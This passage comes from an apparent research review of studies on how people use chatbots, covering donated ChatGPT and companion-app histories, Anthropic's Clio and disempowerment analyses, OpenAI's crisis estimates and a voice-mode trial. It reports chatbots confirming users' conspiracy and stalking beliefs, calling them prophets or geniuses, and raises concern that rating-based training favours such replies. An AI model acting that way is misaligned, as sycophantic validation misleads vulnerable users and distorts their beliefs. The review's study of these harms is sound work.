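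Karnam and colleagues think that successful suggestions lead to longer conversations. They may be right, but longer conversations also give the chatbot more chances to make suggestions, and every accepted offer adds a turn by definition. The label doesn't record what the chatbot suggested, so an offer to shorten an email counts the same as an offer to work out the next stage of a user's imaginary discovery, even though the second would matter far more for belief reinforcement.

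### Changes within the same users

These trends have the same weakness that Hicke and Tomlinson found in Copilot's averages, because people who join later may behave differently from the start. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) addressed this in *How People Use ChatGPT* by comparing each person's behavior over time. They collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website for small paid jobs. A script on each participant's computer removed names and contact details before the upload. The study did not require participants to have 100 conversations, and a quarter of them had 15 or fewer.

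An LLM annotator sorted users' messages into asking for information, requesting a task, and "expressing" (sharing emotions, statements or reflections). For 449 long-term users, the researchers compared the first three active months with the last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of expressive conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points on average, and rose for 81% of these users. Copilot users had changed far less, but over at most six months and on different measures.

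People who started using ChatGPT at different times changed in parallel, which supports the claim that newcomers did not cause the rise. It also counts against the idea that users slowly grow closer to a chatbot as they get to know it, because those who started a year later should then have lagged about a year behind. A change that reaches everyone at once is more likely to come from something outside each user's relationship with the chatbot, such as a new model.

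More expressive conversations do not necessarily mean more emotional reliance. One of the researchers read 100 expressive conversations from each country and found that nearly all included a request. One user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does, and another described a long-distance relationship at length before asking whether the age gap was acceptable in India.

Donors can also answer questionnaires, which gives researchers some information about life outside the chat. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) asked 766 donors about depressive symptoms in the previous two weeks. The 195 with at least moderate symptoms had more conversations about mental health (5.7% against 3.1%) and loneliness (2.2% against 0.8%), and more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% against 9.7%). An LLM labelled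 conversations for mental health and loneliness, and the team did not validate its labels. The time-of-day figures don't depend on them.

Even so, the differences were too small to identify individuals. Of the people the researchers flagged as having these symptoms based on their language, 34% had them, compared with 25% of the whole sample. The questionnaire covers two weeks and the histories can cover years, so the study also can't show whether the symptoms came before or after the late-night conversations.

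### Transcripts from Replika and Character.AI

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 American adults who used Replika, which is built around a companion, or Character.AI, which hosts characters that users create. According to the team, these were the only companion platforms that let users export their chats at the time. Participants received $5 for the survey and a $15 bonus for sharing their chats, and 167 shared them.

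*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used these donations to study how chatbots respond to vulnerable users. It started with 553 transcripts and excluded those with little beyond greetings, as well as role-play in which the user wrote as a narrator or a fictional character. That left 47 transcripts from Replika and 98 from Character.AI. The filter makes sense for studying sincere distress, but it could also exclude transcripts in which the user had come to believe the story.

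The Replika transcripts have a mean length of 564 turns and a median of 30, counting each message as a turn. The shorter half of the transcripts contains less than 3% of all the messages. Any total for Replika therefore mainly describes a few very long relationships, so Chu and colleagues base their conclusions on the 47 transcripts instead of the 26,492 messages.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash sorted users' messages into five types: distress with an outside cause, distress without one, requests for help with a personal problem, statements of significant belief, and everything else. It sorted replies into seven types, including advice, follow-up questions, emotional validation and agreement with a belief. Its agreement with two human annotators (κ = 0.70 and 0.59) was close to their agreement with each other (0.66).

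The team then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to each type of message. This method infers the rewards that would best explain a chatbot's replies, taking into account how users tend to continue. On conversations held back for testing, it did about as well overall as counting how often each type of reply followed each type of message, so readers can treat the results much like frequencies.

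When users described distress without an outside cause, Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, perhaps because its transcripts cover 112 different characters. The third, a research chatbot running on GPT-4.1, tended to give advice. It was 25 percentage points more likely to do so than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika. When users asked for help, all three most often gave practical support.

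The replies most relevant to belief reinforcement are those that follow a user's statement of belief, but the evidence on them is limited. GPT-4.1 agreed with users several times as often after these statements as after any other type of message, although it most often replied with a follow-up question. Some of that difference is inevitable, because other messages often contain nothing to agree with. Belief statements made up only 2.2% of user messages, and Gemini's labels missed more than half of the agreeing replies that human annotators marked. The labels also don't record whether a belief was false.

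The GPT-4.1 conversations came from a second study by Hwang and colleagues, in which 110 users of companion apps talked to the research chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the final week, 84 remained. The chatbot's instructions told the model it was an AI companion and limited its replies to 150 words, although Chu and colleagues describe them as minimal and intended to bring out default behavior. Differences between the three chatbots may therefore come from the instructions and the setting as well as the models.

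As the weeks passed, the chatbot asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions. The probability of asking one fell by 6.5 percentage points a week when the distress had an outside cause and by 8.3 points when it did not. When there was no outside cause, the chatbot also set limits, disagreed or referred users elsewhere more often, but disagreement accounted for only 8% of that increase. Chu and colleagues interpret this as gradual disengagement. They detected no change in the mix of users' messages that would explain it. But the chatbot also received the text of earlier sessions, so by the fourth week it may have had less to ask about.

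*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), by another team, examines the users' messages in the same donations. People labeled 14 behaviors related to emotional overreliance in 114 transcripts that contained no role-play. At least one behavior appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, but only 9.8% of user messages contained any. Five transcripts accounted for 60.7% of those messages.

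The 63.2% is a loose measure because the most common behavior was treating the chatbot as a real companion, and asking it about its "life as a spy" was enough to count. Stronger signs were much rarer. In 16 transcripts, users sought comfort from the chatbot in a way the team called emotional dependence, and in five, users said they had no need to talk to other people.

The annotators found harm connected with the chatbot in 12 transcripts, or 10.5%, but the label covers different kinds of events. One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked for his name. He wrote that he was heartbroken and felt the chatbot wasn't listening. His distress counts as harm, although it came from a useless reply rather than reliance on a good one.

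Donated files from these apps are often incomplete. Of the 167 donors, 37 sent only screenshots. Hwang and colleagues report that 139 donors provided records spanning more than a month, but Nguyen and colleagues found a median span of 0.1 days among the 63 people whose files had usable timestamps. These findings can't both be true of the same files, because the first leaves at most 28 donors with shorter records, while the second implies at least 32 with records of only a few hours. The timestamps may cover only part of some files, but until someone resolves the discrepancy, it is safer not to treat these transcripts as complete histories.

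### Who donates and what is missing

Most people who could donate their chats do not. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 of 1,131 Character.AI users (21%) shared theirs for a $20 bonus. The study used a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each person is to donate and adjusts the results accordingly. The adjustment works only to the extent that the survey captures how donors differ from non-donors. It may miss, for example, someone who kept their chats private because of one humiliating conversation but whose survey answers match a donor's.

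| Study | Donors | Material | Use required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnam and colleagues | 300 | 138,231 ChatGPT conversations | 100 conversations and 90 days |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 1,252 | 202,590 ChatGPT conversations | Active use |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 766 | 187,093 ChatGPT conversations | Some earlier use |
| Hwang and colleagues | 167 | Replika and Character.AI chats | Current use |
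| *The Rise of AI Companions* | 237 | 464,687 Character.AI messages | Active use |

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate for ChatGPT. Of 2,884 eligible weekly users, 767 (27%) completed the study and donated. When the team later asked these donors for a second kind of record, those who agreed used ChatGPT about as much as those who declined. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison doesn't include people who never donated.

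Of the 408 donors whose records the team analysed, 76.5% also used another chatbot more than once a month. A complete ChatGPT history can therefore miss the conversations that matter most. For example, someone might use ChatGPT for work but talk to a Character.AI partner every night. Donors can also delete conversations before exporting their data, and researchers could not easily tell.

Of the same 408 people, who were recruited through paid research sites, 68% had used ChatGPT at least once to help with a paid study. Their histories therefore include answers to other researchers' surveys, sometimes about attitudes and preferences, which an annotator could mistake for personal conversations.

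Entry requirements also affect the trends over time. Every participant in InVivoGPT had built up at least 100 conversations and said they used ChatGPT. This excludes people who tried it for a month and left, or who became uneasy about how much they used it and stopped. Such a sample is likely to show growing use even if many other people stopped using ChatGPT. Its figures for 2023 describe the early months of people who became regular users rather than the typical user that year.

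Consent also has limits, because donors can agree only for themselves. Karnam and colleagues found that information about family and friends was among the most common kinds of personal data in the histories. Removing names may not be enough to protect donors or the people they mention. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) both use the four-country histories to study what private information the text can still reveal. For the first study, 212 people in India also donated their Google and YouTube search histories, which give researchers a fuller view of a person's life online but also make that person easier to recognise.

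Sample size is the main obstacle to studying rare harms. If one user in 1,000 fell into a delusional spiral, a random sample of 300 users would have only a 26% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 1,252 would have a 71% chance. People in crisis are probably also less likely to sign up for a paid survey. Researchers who want to read conversations involving rare harms have to look for people who have already been harmed, as Moore and colleagues did, but then they can't tell how common the harm is.

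## Companies' own analyses of their users' conversations

Chatbot companies hold enough conversations to study even rare harms. On a service with 700 million weekly users, a harm to one user in 1,000 would affect 700,000 people. Companies can also usually tell which account each conversation came from. They seldom let outsiders read the conversations, because users confide private matters and competitors could learn a lot from them about a company's customers.

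Some companies publish privacy-preserving analyses instead. Language models label and summarise the conversations, and researchers see only totals and descriptions of groups of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains in detail how Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, does this.

### How Clio works

Clio starts with a sample of conversations and uses a language model to describe an aspect of each one, such as what the user asked for. The model is instructed to leave out private information. Clio also records simple features such as the language and the number of turns.

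Clio then groups similar conversations. As in the study of WildChat users' habits, a program converts each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. A method called k-means places a chosen number of centres among the answers, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. This can produce thousands of groups. Clio discards those with too few conversations or too few different accounts, so it wouldn't keep a group made up of one person's hundred conversations about a divorce.

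For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of the answers and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that might identify a person or a small organisation. Finally, Clio sorts the groups into broader categories.

Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the result with conversations from WildChat. One user asked for things that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". Clio put this conversation in a group about philosophical and existential questions, within a top-level category called "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". It put a question about the computing resources needed to train a language model in the same top-level category.

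In Anthropic's own tests of the privacy measures, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The auditor had scored 98% on a set of 1,237 test examples. But the system gives no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines ways of extracting private information from its output.

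Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations with Clio costs about $49, so a university could easily afford such an analysis if it had the conversations.

### What the summaries leave out

When people checked Clio's summaries of 200 conversations, they judged 96% accurate. Most errors were in long conversations about several topics, where the model sometimes left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. This helps a safety team, but it could make a conversation mostly about cooking seem to be mostly about poisons.

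In a larger test, Clio sorted 19,476 artificial conversations into 20 known categories with 94% accuracy. On a second set about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. Some of the categories in that set overlapped, including fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices. Claude wrote all the test conversations, and real ones are probably messier.

A topic summary also leaves out the order of events. It might record that a user discussed a theory of physics, but not that the user was doubtful at turn 10 and certain at turn 90. Researchers can ask the model about such changes, but only if they think of the question beforehand.

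Rare events are harder to detect because Clio removes small groups on purpose. If a dozen people developed the same unusual delusion, Clio would either drop their conversations or put them in a larger group with a vaguer title. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious cases and can't prove that something never happens.

The results also depend on how Anthropic draws the sample. Sometimes it picks conversations at random. Other times it picks Claude's replies at random and analyses the conversations they belong to, which gives long conversations much more weight. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

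These privacy rules apply to research. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its policies, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's policies, but together they revealed a coordinated network. Anthropic can therefore connect conversations across accounts, but its published studies look at them separately because of its privacy policy.

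### Emotional conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used Clio to study "affective" conversations, in which people seek coaching, counselling, companionship, romantic or sexual role-play, or advice about relationships. It started with about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April 2025 and excluded those in which users mainly wanted Claude to write something, such as a story or a blog post.

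This left 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9% of the total. Most were about relationships or personal development. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%. Anthropic points out that it trains Claude to discourage such role-play, so companion apps may show a very different pattern.

The 2.9% is a share of conversations, not of time. Anthropic more recently found that about 6% of one million Claude conversations contained requests for personal advice, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. Health (27%) and careers (26%) were the most common subjects, and relationships accounted for 12%. Requests for advice are not always requests for emotional support, since someone weighing up a job offer may want only practical help. The higher figure therefore does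 not show that emotional use has doubled.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports an average of at most 1.15 conversations per user in any affective category. A few heavy users therefore did not drive the results, but people may still have returned often. If the sample contained one in every 100 conversations, most users with 15 affective conversations would not appear in it, and those who did would contribute an average of 1.07 each. Anthropic likewise warns that the figure does not rule out heavy users.

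The company also studied how users' mood changed within a conversation. For conversations with at least six user messages, a model rated the emotional tone of the first three and the last three. On average, people sounded slightly more positive at the end, although the most common result was no change. Some of the improvement may occur because people tend to describe a problem first and discuss it more calmly later.

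Anthropic finds the lack of clear negative spirals reassuring, but its measure is unsuitable for detecting delusional spirals. Anthropic told the model to rate only the emotion expressed in a message, not its subject, and gave "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive message. If a user began by worrying about an exam and ended up overjoyed, believing they had discovered a new law of physics, the conversation would count as an improvement.

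Anthropic found that longer coaching and counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship. In conversations with more than 50 user messages, people discussed trauma, conflicts at work and whether AI is conscious. The study doesn't report how mood varied with length, so it doesn't show whether the longest conversations ended worse than the others.

Claude resisted something the user said or asked for in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations. Most people asking for advice say nothing that needs resisting, so Claude was not necessarily sycophantic in the rest. The resistance label covers both refusing to recommend a dangerous diet and disputing a false claim. In a test on 100 conversations, Claude's resistance labels matched human labels 89.8% of the time, but if resistance was as rare there as in the full sample, labeling every conversation "no resistance" would have matched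 about as often.

Anthropic did not study extreme patterns of use or the reinforcement of delusions, and it did not follow individual users. It says this makes emotional dependency difficult to study.

### Personal use of ChatGPT

OpenAI reports much higher figures for personal use because it includes everything unrelated to work. Its paper (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is also called *How People Use ChatGPT* but is separate from the four-country study of donated histories. The researchers used automated labels to classify a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations and found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Many of these messages have nothing to do with emotions. For example, about a tenth of all messages involve tutoring.

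By July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary by the United Nations University, gives more than 700 million weekly users and 2.5 billion user messages a day. That is about 25 messages per user per week. The 300 donors in InVivoGPT averaged about 27, including weeks when they didn't use ChatGPT, so they were probably heavier users than average, but not by an enormous margin.

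Chatterji and colleagues also compared people who joined at different times. Those who joined later sent a larger share of messages unrelated to work, but the differences were too small for new users to explain most of the 20-point rise, so people who had been using ChatGPT for longer must have changed too. The donated histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan showed a similar pattern.

### Conversations that could distort beliefs

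*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring belief reinforcement across a whole service. It uses Clio to analyse 1,499,397 Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.

The team considers people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers measured a conversation's potential to lead to disempowerment. They distinguished three forms.

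| Form | Meaning | Example of a severe case | Moderate or severe conversations described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The chatbot could give the user false beliefs | The chatbot confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 7,200 (0.48%) |
| Value judgment distortion potential | The user relies on the chatbot for moral judgments | The user trusts only the chatbot to say what is right | 7,883 (0.53%) |
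| Action distortion potential | The user hands over personal decisions or actions | The user lets the chatbot decide in many areas of life | 13,172 (0.88%) |

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. In a test, it also removed about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of the remaining 110,233 conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe for every form.

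Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Severe cases of the other two forms were rarer. The team calculates that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion potential daily.

The problem was most common in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one form, as did about 5% of those about health or society. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

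In one group of severe cases, Claude told users that people were stalking them or conspiring against them. It treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", while users asked "am I crazy?" and added more suspicions. In another group, Claude agreed that users were prophets or divine beings. According to the summaries, many of these conversations ran to dozens of turns, far longer than is typical.

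The 0.076% figure covers more than delusional spirals. Under the rules, reality distortion also includes invented information and overconfident claims about what another person thinks or feels, and other people's thoughts were its most common subject. For example, someone whose chatbot insists that a colleague is secretly in love with them may be badly misled without having a delusion.

The severe category also excludes some of the cases most relevant to this report. In one group of conversations, Claude told users they had made revolutionary discoveries in physics or mathematics, using words like "GENIUS" and "you've solved it". The study rates this group as moderate, so a conversation like those Allan Brooks describes might fall outside the 0.076%.

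It is also hard to tell how reliable the ratings are. The team compared Opus's ratings of 50 conversations with one person's. The two ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. The second figure is less useful for judging the headline rate, because it counts a moderate conversation rated as severe as agreement. Moderate cases of reality distortion potential outnumber severe ones by about five to one. If Opus had mistakenly rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, more than half of the severe total would be wrong.

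Sharma and colleagues report that reality distortion potential escalated during most conversations where it was moderate or severe. They got this result by having Opus read 132 group descriptions, averaging about 55 conversations each. If a description mentioned escalation, they counted every conversation in the group as escalating, even if only 30 of them had. So the study gives good examples of escalation but only a rough idea of how common it is.

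### Signs that users were affected

The team also looked for signs that the potential for disempowerment had become real, which it calls actualized disempowerment. For reality distortion, these signs included users telling Claude that it had opened their eyes, or acting on a false belief by, for example, ending a relationship, confronting supposed conspirators or preparing a public announcement. Such signs appeared in 0.048% of all conversations, equivalent to about one in ten of the 7,200 with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. Most of these users expressed no regret.

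The rate of action distortion was 0.018%. Typically, someone sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then came back to say that sending it had been a mistake or that the message hadn't sounded like them.

Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a likely lower bound because people often don't return to tell a chatbot what happened. But the annotator's errors could also make the rates too high, and the team tested this part of it on only a handful of real cases. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the 7,200 conversations, those errors would make up half of the 0.048%. The annotator also can't determine whether Claude caused the belief. A user who thanks Claude for opening their eyes may have already held the belief and enjoyed hearing it confirmed.

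### Vulnerability, attachment and dependence

The study also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence on the chatbot, and treating it as an authority. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or immediate danger, appeared in about one in 300 conversations. The summaries of these conversations describe people facing abuse, bereavement, illness or financial collapse, often several at once.

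Severe dependence included asking Claude whether to shower or eat first. Severe attachment included treating Claude as a spouse and keeping "memory files" so that the relationship could continue in a new conversation. The most attached users may therefore continue the relationship across many conversations, but the study could not follow them from one conversation to the next.

Conversations with stronger amplifying factors generally had more disempowerment potential and more signs of actual disempowerment. Attachment and treating the chatbot as an authority had the strongest links with those signs. Some of this is because the labels overlap. For example, saying "you know better than me" counts towards authority, while the very similar remark that one trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance counts towards value judgment distortion. The same model also rated everything from the same text,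 so a user who sounded desperate could score highly on several measures. That would create a link even if desperation did not make anyone easier to mislead.

### What users liked, and the rise during 2025

Claude users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three forms of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, the ratings were well below average, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it.

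A company that trained its chatbot to earn positive ratings might therefore also train it to confirm false beliefs. To test this, the team generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude. It then used a preference model to choose among them. A preference model is a program used in training chatbots that scores replies by how much people are expected to prefer them. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as replies picked without the model.

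The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 had been released shortly before June. However, the rise took several months, and one would expect a new model to cause a more sudden jump.

An increase in conversations about personal subjects explains part of the rise, but the rate also went up within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to reveal their problems. The people giving ratings may also have changed. For example, suppose that 5 of 100 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 40 are complaints about faulty code. If a better model prevents 30 of the complaints, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to about 7%, even though the number of such conversations stays the same. Sharma and colleagues do not choose between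 these explanations. They had to use rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Anthropic's studies count conversations, while OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many people show signs of a crisis in a given week. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, which included defining the warning signs and good replies.

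| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The chatbot had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that 560,000 people showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that each of the other two groups included 1.2 million people. Some people belong to more than one group, so the figures can't be added together.

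OpenAI calls the estimates initial and says they may change materially. It had to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases, and with events this rare, even a few false alarms can change the result. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, false alarms would account for 0.05 percentage points of the 0.07% estimate for psychosis and mania. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. OpenAI did not publish either error rate.

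OpenAI may have flagged each user on the basis of only a few messages. At 25 user messages per person a week, 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users works out to an average of three or four flagged messages per flagged user, or about seven if OpenAI also counted the chatbot's replies.

A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. The yearly share would be 0.07% if the same users had signs of psychosis every week, but about 3.6% if they were different people each week. The first pattern would suggest lasting illness and the second many short episodes. OpenAI could distinguish between them by following accounts over time.

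OpenAI's 0.07% and the Claude study's 0.076% are similar by coincidence. OpenAI's figure is the share of weekly users with signs of illness, while the Claude study's is the share of conversations in which the chatbot might distort someone's beliefs. A chatbot can give excellent replies to a user with psychosis or mislead a healthy one.

OpenAI does not report how often ChatGPT affirmed a delusion when a user expressed one, which would be the most important number for belief reinforcement. It gives only a relative change, estimating that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies in difficult mental-health conversations by 65% compared with the August version. After that reduction, 17.5% of replies would still be undesirable if half had been before, but only 3.5% if the starting rate was 10%. The company's test scores can't supply the missing rate because the tests consist of deliberately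 difficult cases and do not represent ordinary use, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

Judging the replies is difficult too. Clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time.

In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI also listed long conversations among the areas where its safeguards needed strengthening. In a later post on "safety summaries", OpenAI wrote that signs of risk can be spread across many messages or hidden in ordinary conversations. That work covers self-harm and harm to others, but not yet false beliefs. In another update, OpenAI announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

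### What outsiders can check

Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and definitions, so other researchers can apply the same labels to WildChat or to donated histories. But they can't apply them to the same Claude conversations, and if they get a different result on other data, the difference could come from the model, the users or the annotator. Outsiders have neither the conversations behind OpenAI's estimates nor the error rates of the system that labelled them. The companies also decide which questions to ask and which results to publish. Tamkin and colleagues say that releasing usage data can put a company at a commercial disadvantage.

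The Claude study assessed each transcript separately, which limited what even Anthropic's own researchers could learn. If a user had 40 conversations in a month, and in each one Claude agreed with a slightly more extreme version of the same theory, all 40 might count as mild, and the study would record no moderate or severe case. A user who argued with Claude for one evening, accepted a wild claim and dismissed it the next morning could count as severe.

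## Heavy use and emotional reliance on ChatGPT

Anthropic's studies examined conversations separately, while OpenAI has also followed individual users across conversations to find out whether heavy chatbot use is associated with emotional reliance. Phang and colleagues combined an analysis of ChatGPT use in late 2024 with a four-week trial run jointly with the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in more detail.

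### The search for affective cues

The team expected speech to engage people emotionally more than typing does, so it studied Advanced Voice Mode, in which ChatGPT listens and replies aloud in real time. Each day, the team added the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages to a group of "power users", where they stayed for the rest of the study. The controls were a random sample of people who used the same voice mode, so neither group includes people who only type.

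Twenty-five classifiers then checked the transcripts. Five broad ones screen each conversation and cover loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. The other 20 are narrower. Twelve look for specific behavior in the user's messages, such as requests for comfort or a stated preference for the chatbot over people. Six look for behavior in the chatbot's messages, such as claims to be sentient, and two look for behavior in an exchange between both sides, such as agreeing on a title like "girlfriend".

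Because of the screening, a conversation about tyre pressure should need only five checks instead of 25. The reported 36 million classifications of 3 million conversations come to about 12 per conversation, so on average about seven narrow classifiers seem to have run, and the first level was evidently not very strict. The model also has instructions to ignore any story the user wants help writing, which should keep some fictional love scenes out of the results.

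### A few users with many cues

Power users triggered every classifier more often than the controls did, and some, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often. Phang and colleagues took the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English and calculated the share of each person's conversations that triggered each classifier. Most of them rarely or never triggered most classifiers, often doing so in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a small number of people did so in more than half of their conversations.

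These 6,000 were already among the heaviest voice users, so such people are presumably even rarer among everyone who uses ChatGPT. The team ranked users separately for each classifier, so someone near the top for using pet names could be near the bottom for seeking support. The results therefore don't identify a single group of emotionally engaged users.

An average doesn't show this kind of concentration. If 2% of users had cues in 60% of their conversations and the rest had none, the average would be the same as if every user had cues in 1.2% of theirs.

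In mid-November 2024, OpenAI showed both groups an 11-question survey, and 4,076 people answered. The groups gave similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed. Only a minority in either group considered it a friend. The survey appeared on ChatGPT's website, but voice mode had started out on phones, so the survey probably missed many people who talked to ChatGPT only on a phone.

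The survey gives some support to the classifiers, but only about 400 people, far fewer than 4,076, had both answered it and held mostly English conversations that the team could compare with their answers. Those who called ChatGPT a friend had more conversations in which they expressed affection, sought support or attributed human qualities to the chatbot. This suggests that the labels reflect something about how people feel, at least on average.

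### Trend lines over three months

To see whether individual users changed, the team calculated the share of each person's conversations that triggered a classifier on each day, and fitted a straight line:

share on day *t* ≈ *a* + *b* × *t*

The slope *b* is positive if cues became more common. The team calculated it only for people with at least 14 days of use, roughly the more active half of the power users. Most slopes were close to zero or negative, but cues increased for a small share of users.

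Some of the downward trends may result from how people were selected for the group. They entered it on a day when they had used voice mode exceptionally heavily, and people selected at a peak tend to drop back afterward. For example, someone who talked to ChatGPT for hours after a bad day at work would probably use it less, and with less emotional language, over the following weeks.

Chance would produce some rising lines too. If a user has one conversation a day for 14 days, and the probability of a cue stays at 30%, the fitted line will still rise by 40 percentage points or more about one time in six. With 90 days of data, it will rise by 17 points or more equally often. The rising lines alone therefore don't show that anyone was growing attached to ChatGPT, though some users may have been.

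A straight line can also miss a temporary rise in emotional conversation, which is the pattern that matters most for delusional spirals. If someone's conversations were intensely emotional for three weeks in the middle of the period and ordinary before and after, the slope would be close to zero.

### The 28-day trial

The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 (39%) completed the trial and received $100. Each participant had a special ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of task.

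One version used text only. The other two used voice, one instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and the other to be formal and emotionally restrained. Some participants received a personal topic each day, such as their most treasured memory, while others received an impersonal one, such as how to budget. The rest could talk about anything.

Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness, socialising with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which includes preoccupation and loss of control. The table gives Fang and colleagues' regression coefficients for each score at the end of the trial. A negative coefficient means a lower score. All the models adjust for the earlier score, age and gender.

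| Outcome | Engaging voice, compared with text | Neutral voice, compared with text | Personal topics, compared with free choice | More time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising | +0.03 (not significant) | None highlighted | None highlighted | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

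The differences between versions and tasks are small. The largest, −0.11 for dependence, is at most about 0.15 standard deviations. Most participants' dependence scores also had little room to fall. After the first week, the average was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1.

Voice appeared slightly healthier than text, but this advantage shrank with longer daily use, and people who used the neutral voice for longer socialised less and had more problematic use than comparable text users. The main statistical models also adjust for time spent with the chatbot, although the version people used affected that time. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16. If a voice reduced dependence per minute but led people to talk for more minutes, the adjusted results would include the reduction but leave out the effect of the extra minutes.

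The rule for estimating time also biases the comparison between text and voice, because it probably underestimates text use more than voice use. A text user with five recorded minutes may have spent ten. If longer use is associated with worse outcomes, text users will appear to have worse outcomes than voice users with the same recorded time.

In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 ordinary conversations on the live service, voice conversations triggered most classifiers 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. When participants in the trial were randomly assigned to voice or text, there was no such gap, and the text conversations contained the most emotional content overall. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional engagement choose voice. Logs can therefore mislead about causes, since even a tenfold difference in cues came largely from who had chosen each mode.

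The engaging voice expressed more affection than the neutral one, but users did not clearly respond with more of their own.

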